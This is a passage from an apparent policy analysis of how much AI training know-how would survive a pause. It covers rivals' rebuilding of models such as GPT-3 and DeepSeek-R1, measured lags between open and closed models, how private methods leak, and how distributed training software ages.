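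The formal definition helps explain why, because it depends on the agent A. A missing detail is tacit only for readers who can't work it out. For example, DeepSeek's V4 report mentions a "longer stage" of ordinary attention without giving its length. A novice would be stuck there, but a reader familiar with dozens of similar runs could propose a sensible length and a way to check it with little compute. The same report therefore supports a higher floor for the experienced reader.

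Small improvements in the reader can matter a lot when the records leave many gaps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the records leave 100 decisions open, the reader has the same chance of getting each one right, and each mistake takes two weeks to find and fix.

| Probability of getting a decision right | Average number of mistakes | Chance of making none | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 5 | 0.6 percent | 10 weeks |
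| 99 percent | 1 | 37 percent | 2 weeks |
| 99.9 percent | 0.1 | 90 percent | 1.4 days |

A reader who is right 95 percent of the time would almost never produce a working recipe at the first attempt, while one who is right 99.9 percent of the time usually would. Real mistakes are not independent, and one can hide another, as happened when o3-mini built on its own code. Mistakes also vary enormously in how far they set the work back, and one that shows up in a small trial might waste an hour.

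The main reason to be careful about applying these tests to frontier training is their small scale. Prime Intellect's 10,000 runs used about 14,000 chip-hours, or 1.4 each. A four-month run on 10,000 H100s uses about 29 million chip-hours, roughly 20 million times as much as one of those runs. An agent that needs thousands of attempts could therefore work only on questions that small models can answer. Raff's failures with clusters are also a reason to expect even a good reader to have trouble at full scale. Rival laboratories have rebuilt one another's models at scale, and their work provides evidence about large-scale training that these experiments can't provide.

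Readers could keep improving during a pause on training. PaperRepro's advantage over simpler systems came from software built around a fixed model, and people could keep developing such software while all large training runs were halted. The floor could therefore be higher in the fifth year of a pause than in the first, even if nobody added to the archive.

The experiments also had known results to aim for. The agents in the speedrun had a time to beat, and PaperRepro had the scores in the paper. A team rebuilding a 2026 model would have published test scores and, for a few models, loss curves. If the team wanted a model more capable than any on record, it would have no such figures for judging whether a disappointing run resulted from a mistake or was the best the recipe could do.

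## How rivals rebuilt frontier models from what was public

AI companies have spent years and substantial budgets copying one another's models, usually without the original model's data or training code. These copies are messier evidence than an experiment, because nobody controlled what the copiers knew. But they show how much people with enough chips have been able to rebuild from an incomplete public record.

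### GPT-3 and its open successors

OpenAI's May 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's dimensions, main settings and test scores, and described the data in general terms. OpenAI kept the weights and training code private. Two years later, Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3.

Susan Zhang and colleagues took most of OPT's settings from the GPT-3 paper, partly to reduce the risk of instability. They followed Megatron-LM for the model's starting weights. Megatron-LM is a public training framework from Nvidia that included an example script for a model of GPT-3's size. They then compared OPT with GPT-3 on 16 language tasks. Without worked examples in the prompt, OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and fell short on three, and both models behaved erratically on the other three. OPT lagged further behind when the prompt contained examples.

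Some of that shortfall may not be real. On the MultiRC reading test, the team could not reproduce GPT-3's published score even by querying GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service, so the two teams had probably run the test differently. A successor working from an archive would have the same doubts about many published scores, and might not have the original model to check them against.

The two-year gap is a poor measure of how hard the copying was, since Meta's engineers had their chips for only three months. For most of those two years, few groups outside the big companies could afford to try. Zhang's team estimated that trials, comparison models and downtime roughly doubled the project's carbon emissions, which suggests that the whole project used about twice as much computing as the final run.

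BigScience finished a model of that size, BLOOM, in July 2022, after three and a half months of training on a French public supercomputer. BLOOM covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, so it was more a rival to GPT-3 than a copy. *BLOOM* (2022) explains that the group considered reproducing an existing architecture exactly, but chose from designs that had already worked at scale and that public software supported reasonably well.

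That requirement ruled out mixture-of-experts models, the design that DeepSeek and others now use. Researchers had published papers on the design since 2017, but BigScience, with its hundreds of researchers, found no widely used software that could train such a model on GPUs at scale.

### A method that OpenAI withheld

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, and that accuracy rose with more training and more time to think. It withheld the details of the method and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1's preview, DeepSeek announced R1 and said it performed on par with o1 (DeepSeek, 2025). DeepSeek had released its own preview two months earlier.

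In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared R1 with the December version of o1. They used OpenAI's published scores because they had trouble accessing o1 from China.

| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics (percent) | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 2061 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs (percent) | 48.9 | 49.2 |
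| Aider-Polyglot, code editing (percent) | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (percent) | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts (percent) | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 matched o1 best in mathematics and competitive programming, where a program can check the answer and so give reinforcement learning a clear reward. It was far behind on obscure facts, which a model mostly learns in pretraining.

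DeepSeek was well prepared to build R1. It had just finished training the base model, DeepSeek-V3, and its researchers had published their reinforcement-learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), early in 2024, months before o1 appeared. They tested their approach on a model of about 30 billion parameters before applying it to one more than 20 times larger. Generating training examples and doing the final runs, which used 512 H800 chips, took 147,000 chip-hours in total, or $294,000 at $2 an hour, excluding the cost of V3.

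An H800 calculates about as fast as an H100, so at the rate the MIRI draft assumes, those hours come to at most 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is probably much lower, because chips run well below their top speed while a model is writing answers. An advance like R1's might therefore have needed only a few times the 10^23 FLOP that the draft allows for further training of existing models, and perhaps no more than that limit.

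Media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). DeepSeek told the referees of its R1 paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI models, but say they did not include these deliberately.

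V3 can't have learned to imitate o1 from those pages, because its data ended in July 2024, before o1 was public. It could still have gained some of the ability of earlier OpenAI models from them. DeepSeek has not released the data needed to check whether later training stages used text from OpenAI models. Other teams soon got large gains from the same kind of reinforcement learning without any examples from o1, which is the best outside support for DeepSeek's account.

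### From 30 points to 50

DeepSeek released R1's weights and described its method. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Chong Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, DeepSeek had still not released the training data or the settings for the main training stages by May 2025. One of the best documented attempts is *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong. It appeared on 17 March, eight weeks after R1.

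Yu's team trained a smaller open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, rather than trying to rebuild R1 itself. DeepSeek had also applied its method to this model and reported 47 percent on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest with 30 problems. Both teams started from the same model, so pretraining could not explain any difference in the results. Using GRPO as published, Yu's team scored 30 percent.

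GRPO has the model write a group of answers to each problem, 16 in this case, and compares every answer with the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r is the answer's reward, which is 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage A is positive and less likely if A is negative. If four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58.

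The team closed the gap by making five additions, one after another.

| Version | AIME 2024 score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO as published | 30 | |
| Ignoring answers cut off at the length limit | 36 | +6 |
| Raising the upper clip | 38 | +2 |
| Penalising length gradually | 41 | +3 |
| Weighting every token equally | 42 | +1 |
| Dropping problems that teach nothing | 50 | +8 |
| DeepSeek's result, for comparison | 47 | |

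The first addition deals with answers cut off at the maximum length. Training usually penalizes them, but the reasoning may have been sound up to that point, so the penalty gives the model a misleading signal. Yu and colleagues left these answers out of the calculation.

The clip limits how much each round of training can change a token's probability. The usual setting is 0.2, so a token with a probability of 1 percent can rise only to 1.2 percent, while one at 90 percent can rise all the way to 100. Phrases that were already likely therefore take over, the model's answers become nearly identical, and it stops finding alternatives. Yu's team raised the upper limit to 0.28 and kept the lower one at 0.2. Because the increases compound, the rare token could reach about 12 percent after ten rounds instead of 6.

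The third addition brought back a penalty for length, but made it gradual. Answers of up to 16,384 tokens lose nothing. Beyond that, the penalty grows linearly, reaching a full point at 20,480 tokens.

GRPO also averages within each answer before averaging across answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. As a result, the model learns too little from long reasoning, whether good or gibberish. Giving all tokens equal weight added only one point, but the team valued it because it made training steadier.

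The team's largest gain came from discarding problems whose 16 answers were all right or all wrong, and sampling until the batch was full of problems with mixed results. When all the answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. As the model improves, more problems become too easy, so without this step the useful part of each batch shrinks.

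The contribution of each change is less certain than the total gain. Yu and colleagues tested the additions in only one order, so a change made last may get credit for what earlier ones made possible. They averaged 32 attempts at the contest, which reduces the effect of luck in answering but not in training. Their final lead over DeepSeek is less than the 3.3 points that one problem is worth. They used half as many training steps, but each step required more answers because they discarded some.

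A later version of DeepSeek's paper supplies many of the settings that the copiers lacked, including those for the 32-billion-parameter run.

| Setting | DeepSeek's run | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per problem | 16 | 16 |
| Answers per round | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10^−6 | 1 × 10^−6 |
| Longest permitted answer (tokens) | 32,768 | 20,480 |
| Penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model | Yes, small | None |

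DeepSeek's longer limit would have cut off fewer answers, so DAPO's first six-point gain may come partly from fixing a problem that its own shorter limit made worse. For R1, Guo and colleagues set the clip to 10, which lets a token's probability rise elevenfold in a round. They call this setting crucial and warn that too low a value stops the model from learning from many of its tokens. Yu's team had found a similar problem and fixed it with a much smaller change.

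The two teams reached about the same score with different recipes. This is encouraging for anyone rebuilding from an archive, because they don't need to recover the original recipe if several work. Finding one took experience, though. Yu and colleagues warn that small changes in data or settings can greatly change the result, and that well-reasoned changes often fail to work as expected. They recommend watching the length of answers, the reward, and how varied the model's choices are. They also found that a rising reward during training was a poor guide to scores on new problems, so a newcomer watching only the reward could have mistaken a bad run for a good one.

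### What the copiers had besides papers

DAPO's contributor list names 37 people, with six credited for the algorithm and 18 for infrastructure. The team used verl, a public reinforcement learning framework, and five of the nine people who wrote the verl paper also worked on DAPO. Any outsider could download the same software, but few could ask its creators for help when it didn't work properly.

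Most copiers also started from a model that someone else had pretrained. Of the 15 reinforcement-learning projects that Chong Zhang and colleagues list, ten began with one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and four with models already trained on R1's outputs. Only Xiaomi's MiMo used a base model of its own. The speed of these replications is therefore evidence about a late and fairly cheap stage of training, but almost no evidence about how quickly a team could pretrain a base model.

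Many other projects avoided the difficulty of reinforcement learning by training a smaller model to imitate answers that R1 had written, a process called distillation. Hugging Face's Open-R1 collected 220,000 mathematics problems, had R1 write two to four solutions to each, and checked most of the solutions with a program. DeepSeek had distilled smaller models in the same way, using about 800,000 examples that it did not release.

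| Project | Training examples | AIME 2024, about 7 billion parameters | AIME 2024, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own distilled models | 800,000 | 55.5 | 72.6 |
| Open-R1 | 94,000 problems, its better subset | 36.7 | |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 31.3 | 68.0 |
| Light-R1 | about 79,000 | | 73.0 |
| AM | 1.4 million | | 72.7 |
| s1K-1.1 | 1,000 | | 56.7 |

Only the larger copies matched DeepSeek within four months. The comparison is rough because the projects started from different versions of Qwen. Among these open projects, only Light-R1 reported properly checking its data for questions from popular tests, so some of the other scores may be too high.

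DeepSeek's results give a rough idea of how much access to a finished model helps. The same Qwen model scored 47 on AIME after reinforcement learning alone and 72.6 after training to imitate R1. Training on just 1,000 well-chosen examples brought a 32-billion-parameter model to 56.7, above DAPO's score, though that model had already had extra training. Distillation passes on a skill without anyone having to explain it, and R1's weights would survive a pause. But distillation is much less help to a team that wants to surpass the models it is imitating.

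Copiers also knew that the goal was reachable. After o1, a laboratory could justify spending months on long reasoning because somebody had already made it work. DeepSeek then left others with fewer approaches to try by reporting that simple rules for checking answers were enough and that the model could start without human examples of reasoning. Published scores also gave copiers a target. Without DeepSeek's score of 47, Yu's team might have accepted 30 as the best the method could do, much as the physicists in Collins's sapphire study accepted a value that was far too low.

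Hiring seems to have mattered less to R1 than one might expect. The paper lists 18 core contributors and credits DeepSeek's own staff with the main ideas, including GRPO and the unusually large clip ratio. This does not rule out informal contact with people elsewhere, which researchers seldom record.

### The same papers with worse results

Teams publish their successful copies but tend to keep failures private, so the cases above probably make copying look easier than it is.

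The clearest public disappointment is Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025. Meta had plenty of chips and could read everything DeepSeek had published, yet the model fell short of what people expected from a leading laboratory. DeepSeek's latest papers had come out only months earlier, when Meta's plans were already well advanced, so Llama 4 is not a clean test of whether published research is enough. Apple is a weaker example. In January 2026 it agreed to base its next models on Google's Gemini, but it had spent far less on chips than its rivals, so a lack of know-how may not have been the main reason.

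Meta responded to its disappointment by hiring researchers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer replied that only a few senior people were getting such offers. The New York Times later reported that Meta had hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, for about $250 million over four years.

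Pay this high has several possible causes, and they have different implications for a pause. Companies may be paying for tacit knowledge, since they would not spend $100 million on something they could download. If so, the public record must leave out much of what matters.

A researcher's value to a company depends partly on how much computing they direct. If a company spends $10 billion a year on chips, someone who makes training 1 percent more efficient saves it $100 million a year. The saving would be the same even if a colleague could learn everything that person knew from a good manual.

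Secrecy may also explain why Meta hires from OpenAI. A recruit from OpenAI knows which experiments failed there, and much of that is probably written down in files that Meta can't read. Such knowledge is private but not tacit, so OpenAI's archive could preserve it through a pause.

Companies also pay for speed. A laboratory in a race might spend $100 million to save two months, even if its existing staff could eventually find the same answer. High pay is therefore consistent with a high floor, as long as that floor takes time to reach.

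Deitke's case suggests that Meta was paying more for promise than for accumulated skill. He had worked at Ai2, which publishes its data and code, so he was not bringing Meta the secrets of a closed laboratory, and at 24 he could not have had decades of practice. He may still have gained unwritten skill from building models at Ai2. Some of these offers may also have been meant to weaken a rival or attract other recruits. The public figures do not separate these motives, so pay is weak evidence about how much know-how the written record contains.

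### Copying after a long pause

Everyone who made these copies was a practicing engineer, so their success shows what experienced people can do with an incomplete record. After a long pause, engineers might have a more complete record, but they would lack that experience. The rivals' other advantages would survive to different degrees.

| What helped the copiers | After a long pause |
|---|---|
| Knowing that the goal is reachable | Survives |
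| Published scores to aim for | Survive, with some doubt about how teams ran the tests |
| Pretrained open-weight models | Survive as files, unless governments remove them |
| Outputs from the original model | Available if its weights survive or it stays in service |
| Public training software | Survives as code, but may not run |
| The people who wrote that software | Increasingly unavailable |
| Other teams working on the same problem | Mostly gone, except in permitted projects |

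Losing other teams may matter more than it appears to. When Yu and colleagues wrote that the wider community was struggling to reproduce DeepSeek's results, they cited seven papers, most of them from the first three months of 2025. From those papers, they could tell that their score of 30 points was probably not just the result of a bug in their own code. Open-Reasoner-Zero, another attempt to reproduce R1, took 72,000 of its 129,000 training problems from Open-R1's collection. A single team in a secret data centre would have to find its own mistakes and build its own data, or rely on AI models to do the work of other teams.

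But the published record is better now than when these teams began. Yu's team released its code, its algorithm and 17,000 problems. The team had rewritten the problems so that every answer is a whole number, which a program can grade without error. For example, where the original answer was 11 − 2√6, the new version asks for 11 + 2 + 6, or 19. A later team doesn't have to discover the five additions, because they are in the code.

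How much that successor would gain depends on whether the software still works. If verl and everything it depends on still ran, the successor could start close to DAPO's 50 points. If they had to write new software from the papers, a more realistic starting point would be the 30 points that an experienced team got on its first attempt, and even that may be optimistic. There is even less evidence for pretraining. The teams that built OPT, BLOOM and DeepSeek-V3 all had current tools and recent experience, so none of these cases shows how long a team without either would need.

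## How far the public record trails the closed frontier

Several groups now routinely measure delays like the one between o1 and R1. Recent estimates put outsiders' test scores about three to seven months behind the closed frontier, meaning the best models and methods that leading developers hold privately. This short lag doesn't mean a pause would leave the public record nearly up to date, because a developer can match a rival's score without learning how the rival got it or publishing its own method.

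### Counting back from an open release

The lag is usually measured as the number of days between the release of an open model's weights and the earlier date when a publicly available closed model first scored as high. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on that date, although its weights had been released only two days before.

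Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, averages the lag over many days. Its Capabilities Index combines dozens of tests using a formula from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

score = σ(α · (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent, and if α is 1, a model one unit better scores 73 percent. Fitting the formula to all the scores at once makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take.

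For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025. This method favors open models, because it counts one as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of resampled versions of the data. If the open model's best-estimate score must be higher than the closed model's, the lag rises to six months. The average score gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Four months is therefore near the low end of the estimates the same data could support.

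The lag is longer in some fields. In October 2026, Barry used a cybersecurity version of the index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place that between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), but warn that some scores come from only a few tests. The British government's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The two groups used different tests, so their figures do not show that the lag has started to grow again.

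Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. It measures ability by how long a task would take a person, using data from the evaluation group METR. The task length that closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)).

| Estimate | Date | Lag of the best open-weight models |
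|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Barry, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, general ability | 3 December 2026 | 3 months for China, 6 for the United States |

### What the scores leave out

The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trailed by about seven months in September 2026 on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Open models also usually do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder on the public ones. Lambert (2026) helps build open models at Ai2, but in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* he thinks that averaged scores make them look better than they are. He expects them to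 stay six to nine months behind.

A single index can also suggest a trend that does not last. Dborin's company blog post *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* predicted that open models would draw level with closed ones on that date. Raschka's calculation, dated the same day, still put the best open model three months behind.

All these measurements start from a closed model's public release, but its developer may have had it for much longer. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that OpenAI spent six months on safety research and other preparation before releasing GPT-4. Adding six months to every lag would overcorrect, because open developers also test their models before release. Public scores could become a worse guide to the closed frontier over time. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in the same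 study, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release.

Open developers can also catch up by training on a closed model's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) discusses Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did this with Claude. MiniMax allegedly had at least ten million exchanges with the model, perhaps 100 billion tokens. By comparison, DeepSeek used only about 4 billion tokens to distill R1 into smaller models. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that such copying lets a developer reach broadly similar ability with several times less computation. The lag between closed and open models is therefore partly the time it takes to copy a model that customers can use, and it is weak evidence of how soon anyone learns the original method.

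Scarce chips, by contrast, can make the lag in scores longer than the lag in methods. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training computation against a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. A developer with a tenth of the computation would be behind even if it knew every method the leader used. The lag in methods could therefore be shorter or longer than the lag in scores, and nobody has separated the two.

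### Three delays after o1

Lag behind the closed frontier can mean the time until a rival matches an ability (capability), until the public can download a model that has it (published weights), or until someone explains how to build it (published methods). The lag in weights can be much longer than the lag in capability, and the lag in methods much longer still. The indexes measure roughly the lag in weights. After OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, the three lags differed in length.

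| What existed outside OpenAI | Date | Days after o1's preview |
|---|---|---|
| A private version at Anthropic, according to a rumour that Epoch AI repeats | Late September 2024 | About 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1's weights, with an outline of its method | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| DAPO's working code, data and settings, for a smaller model | 17 March 2025 | 186 |
| OpenAI's own method | Unpublished | More than 800 so far |

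If the rumour is right, Anthropic had the capability within two weeks but didn't release its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, until February 2025. Anyone watching only public releases would have thought the company was five months behind.

The lag in methods can last indefinitely, as GPT-4 shows. By December 2024, anyone could download DeepSeek-V3, which had passed the original GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index using about a sixth of the computation that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. OpenAI still hasn't published GPT-4's recipe. DeepSeek didn't need that recipe because it had found its own, but it kept its training data private. This is common among open releases. Mozilla examined 16 notable ones and found that none came with the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for.

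Any complete recipe that works would be enough for a team starting after a pause, so the most relevant lag is between the closed frontier and the best fully open models, such as those in the K2-Horizon family. The published estimates track open-weight models in general and do not measure this lag.

### How private methods get out

According to Epoch AI, private methods reach competitors when researchers gossip or change jobs, and when outsiders reconstruct the methods from public hints. Lambert writes that people in Silicon Valley accept that staff go home and chat with friends about their models' latest technical secrets.

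A small academic team took about seven months to partly reconstruct AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The team knew the general design but not the exact architecture or the training techniques. Its program, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3 percent on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2. The team published on the same day that DeepMind released the details of AlphaFold 2, so it had recovered most of the result without them.

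Official publication has slowed. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research To Give Google an Edge* (2025) quotes a Financial Times report that DeepMind holds "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. A DeepMind researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now", referring to the 2017 research behind almost every current language model. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that some papers never come out.

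These cases suggest that an important method stays private for between a few weeks and a year. The diffusion rate in Gan's model implies that half of a gap closes in a little over six months, which is in the same range. But the evidence is biased, because outsiders hear only about the secrets that got out.

If some developers have kept useful secrets, they should have a lasting advantage over the rest. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) looked for such advantages in 809 models released between 2022 and early 2025, allowing for each model's release date and training computation. Some developers of smaller models were up to 61 times more efficient than others. At the frontier, however, computation accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance, which suggests that lacking the secrets would hold back a violator with plenty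 of chips less than it holds back a small laboratory.

Not all of this advantage consists of secrets. The estimate covers anything that makes a developer efficient, including good engineering, which nobody can pass on in a conversation. Efficiency also varied more than fortyfold between models from the same company, so part of the difference may reflect what each model was for.

### What a lag in methods costs

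Better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. If the reduction is a factor of three a year, a team whose methods are L months out of date needs

3^(L/12)

times as much computation as the leader. A four-month lag costs a factor of 3^(4/12), or about 1.4, and a seven-month lag costs 3^(7/12), or about 1.9.

The factor of three is close to the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time ran from 5 to 14 months. The table applies both ends of that interval, and its last column shows how long the four-month run on 10,000 H100s described earlier would take with the older methods.

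| Lag in methods | Extra computation, slow progress (×1.8 a year) | Extra computation, ×3 a year | Extra computation, fast progress (×5.3 a year) | Length of the run at ×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 5.8 months |
| 7 months | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 2.6 times | 7.6 months |
| 24 months | 3.3 times | 9 times | 28 times | 36 months |

At the lags the indexes report, missing methods would add two to four months to breakout time. If computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, a team could make up a seven-month lag in methods by waiting about five and a half months for more chips. The true lag in published methods could be as long as two years for some parts of the training recipe, which would be far more serious.

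The calculation assumes that the lag in scores equals the lag in methods, that the new team can use whatever it reads, and, most importantly, that the missing methods are of average importance. The last assumption may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch to transformers from an older design that read text one token at a time, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, known as Chinchilla scaling.

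Suppose a year's threefold gain came from one method that halves the computation and ten small ones that together save a further third. A team that lacked three of the small methods would need about 13 percent more computation, while a team that lacked only the large one would need twice as much. Companies have the most reason to guard the large ones, but rivals also work hardest to discover them, so it is hard to say which kind would stay hidden in a pause. The savings from transformers and Chinchilla scaling grow with the size of the run. If recent secrets behave the same way, a team that tested its methods in small permitted runs would underestimate how much the missing ones would save in larger runs.

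Some methods don't fit the calculation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which questions whether efficiency improves exponentially, notes that techniques such as reinforcement learning on checkable answers are important but hard to count as efficiency gains. A team without such a technique might not be able to match its results with any realistic amount of extra computation.

### The day of the pause

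In normal times the lag stays roughly constant because laboratories develop new methods as fast as old ones become public. If a pause also halted research, there would be no new methods to keep secret, and the public record would gain on the frontier for as long as existing secrets kept leaking. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes the related argument that developers with little computing power eventually catch up, provided that the progress shared by the whole field does not fall to zero.

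Publication might slow during a pause. A treaty could restrict it, and companies with no new models to sell would have less reason to pay people to write papers. If other laboratories followed DeepMind's six-month rule, up to half a year of finished research would be unpublished when the pause began, and somebody would have to decide whether to release it. Chinese open-weight developers, whose reports are among the best public accounts of recent methods, would have no new large models to report on.

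Leaks through people would probably increase at first, as thousands of engineers looked for other work and had less to lose by talking. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how to limit the spread of a leaked secret as an open research question. But an engineer who explains a method to a new employer, or to a violator, adds nothing to the public record unless somebody writes it down. Telling a violator would shorten that violator's breakout time without raising the minimum know-how available to everyone else.

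Whether a method gets out or disappears is then a race between leaking and forgetting. If each happens at a steady rate, the share of today's secrets that eventually becomes public is

share = T_loss / (T_loss + T_leak)

where T_loss is the time in which half the secrets would be lost if none leaked, and T_leak is the time in which half would leak if none were lost. With invented figures of two years for loss and six months for leaking, 80 percent would come out. If the pause slowed leaking so much that half would take five years, the share would fall to 29 percent.

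The newest methods are the most likely to disappear. When the pause begins, few people will know them, no released model will use them, and the only notes may be a chat thread and some transcripts from AI agents. The methods would survive only in the laboratories' archives, so a government that kept those archives could restart from the frontier while others started months behind it. If the laboratories deleted their archives, even those that invented the methods would have to restart from the public record.

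## How training software ages when nobody runs it at scale

Even if an archive preserved every method in working code, that code might no longer run when a team opened it. Unchanged code can fail because the systems it depends on have changed or vanished, a problem called software rot. Distributed training frameworks are especially exposed to it because they depend on many layers of other people's software.

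### Splitting a model across chips

Engineers split a large model across chips because no single chip can hold it. During training, each parameter needs about 16 bytes of memory for its value, its gradient and the optimiser's running averages. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, so training it takes about 6.5 terabytes, more than 80 H100s can hold.

*TorchTitan* (Liang, Liu et al., 2024) describes a framework from Meta that divides the work of training in up to four ways at once. One way is to split the data, so that each group of chips learns from different text. After each step, the groups combine their corrections so that they all keep the same model. To save memory, each chip stores only a slice of the model and fetches the rest from other chips as needed.

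Splitting the matrices makes several chips each do part of one multiplication. The chips have to exchange results inside every layer, so engineers usually confine this kind of splitting to the eight chips of one machine, where connections are fastest. Splitting by layers gives each group of chips some of the layers, and each group passes its results to the group that holds the next ones. Splitting the text allows training on documents too long for one chip's memory.

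The number of chips is the product of these splits. Liang and colleagues tested the 405-billion-parameter model on 512 H100s, splitting matrices 8 ways, layers 16 ways and data 4 ways (8 × 16 × 4 = 512). A better schedule for passing work between the groups of layers made training 30 percent faster on the same chips.

The framework also synchronizes the chips. If one chip fails to join an exchange, the others wait for it, and the run can hang without showing which chip is at fault. TorchTitan records when each exchange starts and ends so engineers can find that chip. Each chip saves its own slice of a checkpoint while training continues. The framework can later rearrange the slices to split the model differently, which would help a successor with a different cluster.

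Combining these methods well takes skill. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) reports running a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 chips at 52 percent of their theoretical peak, but warns that naive use of the same methods causes problems at thousands of chips. The tests in the TorchTitan paper used at most 512 chips.

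### The layers underneath

A training framework calls on software that calls on other software, down to the chip.

| Layer | Examples | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Training framework | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed, TorchTitan | Settings, checkpoint formats |
| General machine-learning library | PyTorch | Functions, defaults, supported chips |
| Mathematics and communication libraries | cuBLAS, cuDNN, NCCL | Rounding, order of additions, speed |
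| Toolkit for programming the chips | Nvidia's CUDA | Functions, compiler, supported chips |
| Driver and operating system | Nvidia's Linux driver, Ubuntu | Versions that the toolkit accepts |
| Firmware | Built-in software of chips, network cards and switches | Timing, compatibility |
| Hardware | H100s, cables, switches | Breakdowns, replacement by other models |

A change in low-level software can force changes in the software built on it. Newer versions of cuDNN, a library of neural-network operations, stopped supporting Nvidia's Volta chips. PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11* explains that the maintainers could not update cuDNN and keep Volta support in the same build, so they dropped Volta from that build. They withdrew the build one release later, according to PyTorch's *Introducing CUDA 13.2 and Deprecating CUDA 12.8* (2026).

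The layers of training software change quickly. PyTorch 2.13 contained 3,328 changes from 526 contributors since the previous version, according to the Korean PyTorch user group's release announcement. A training framework that nobody updates can fall behind within months.

### How unchanged code fails

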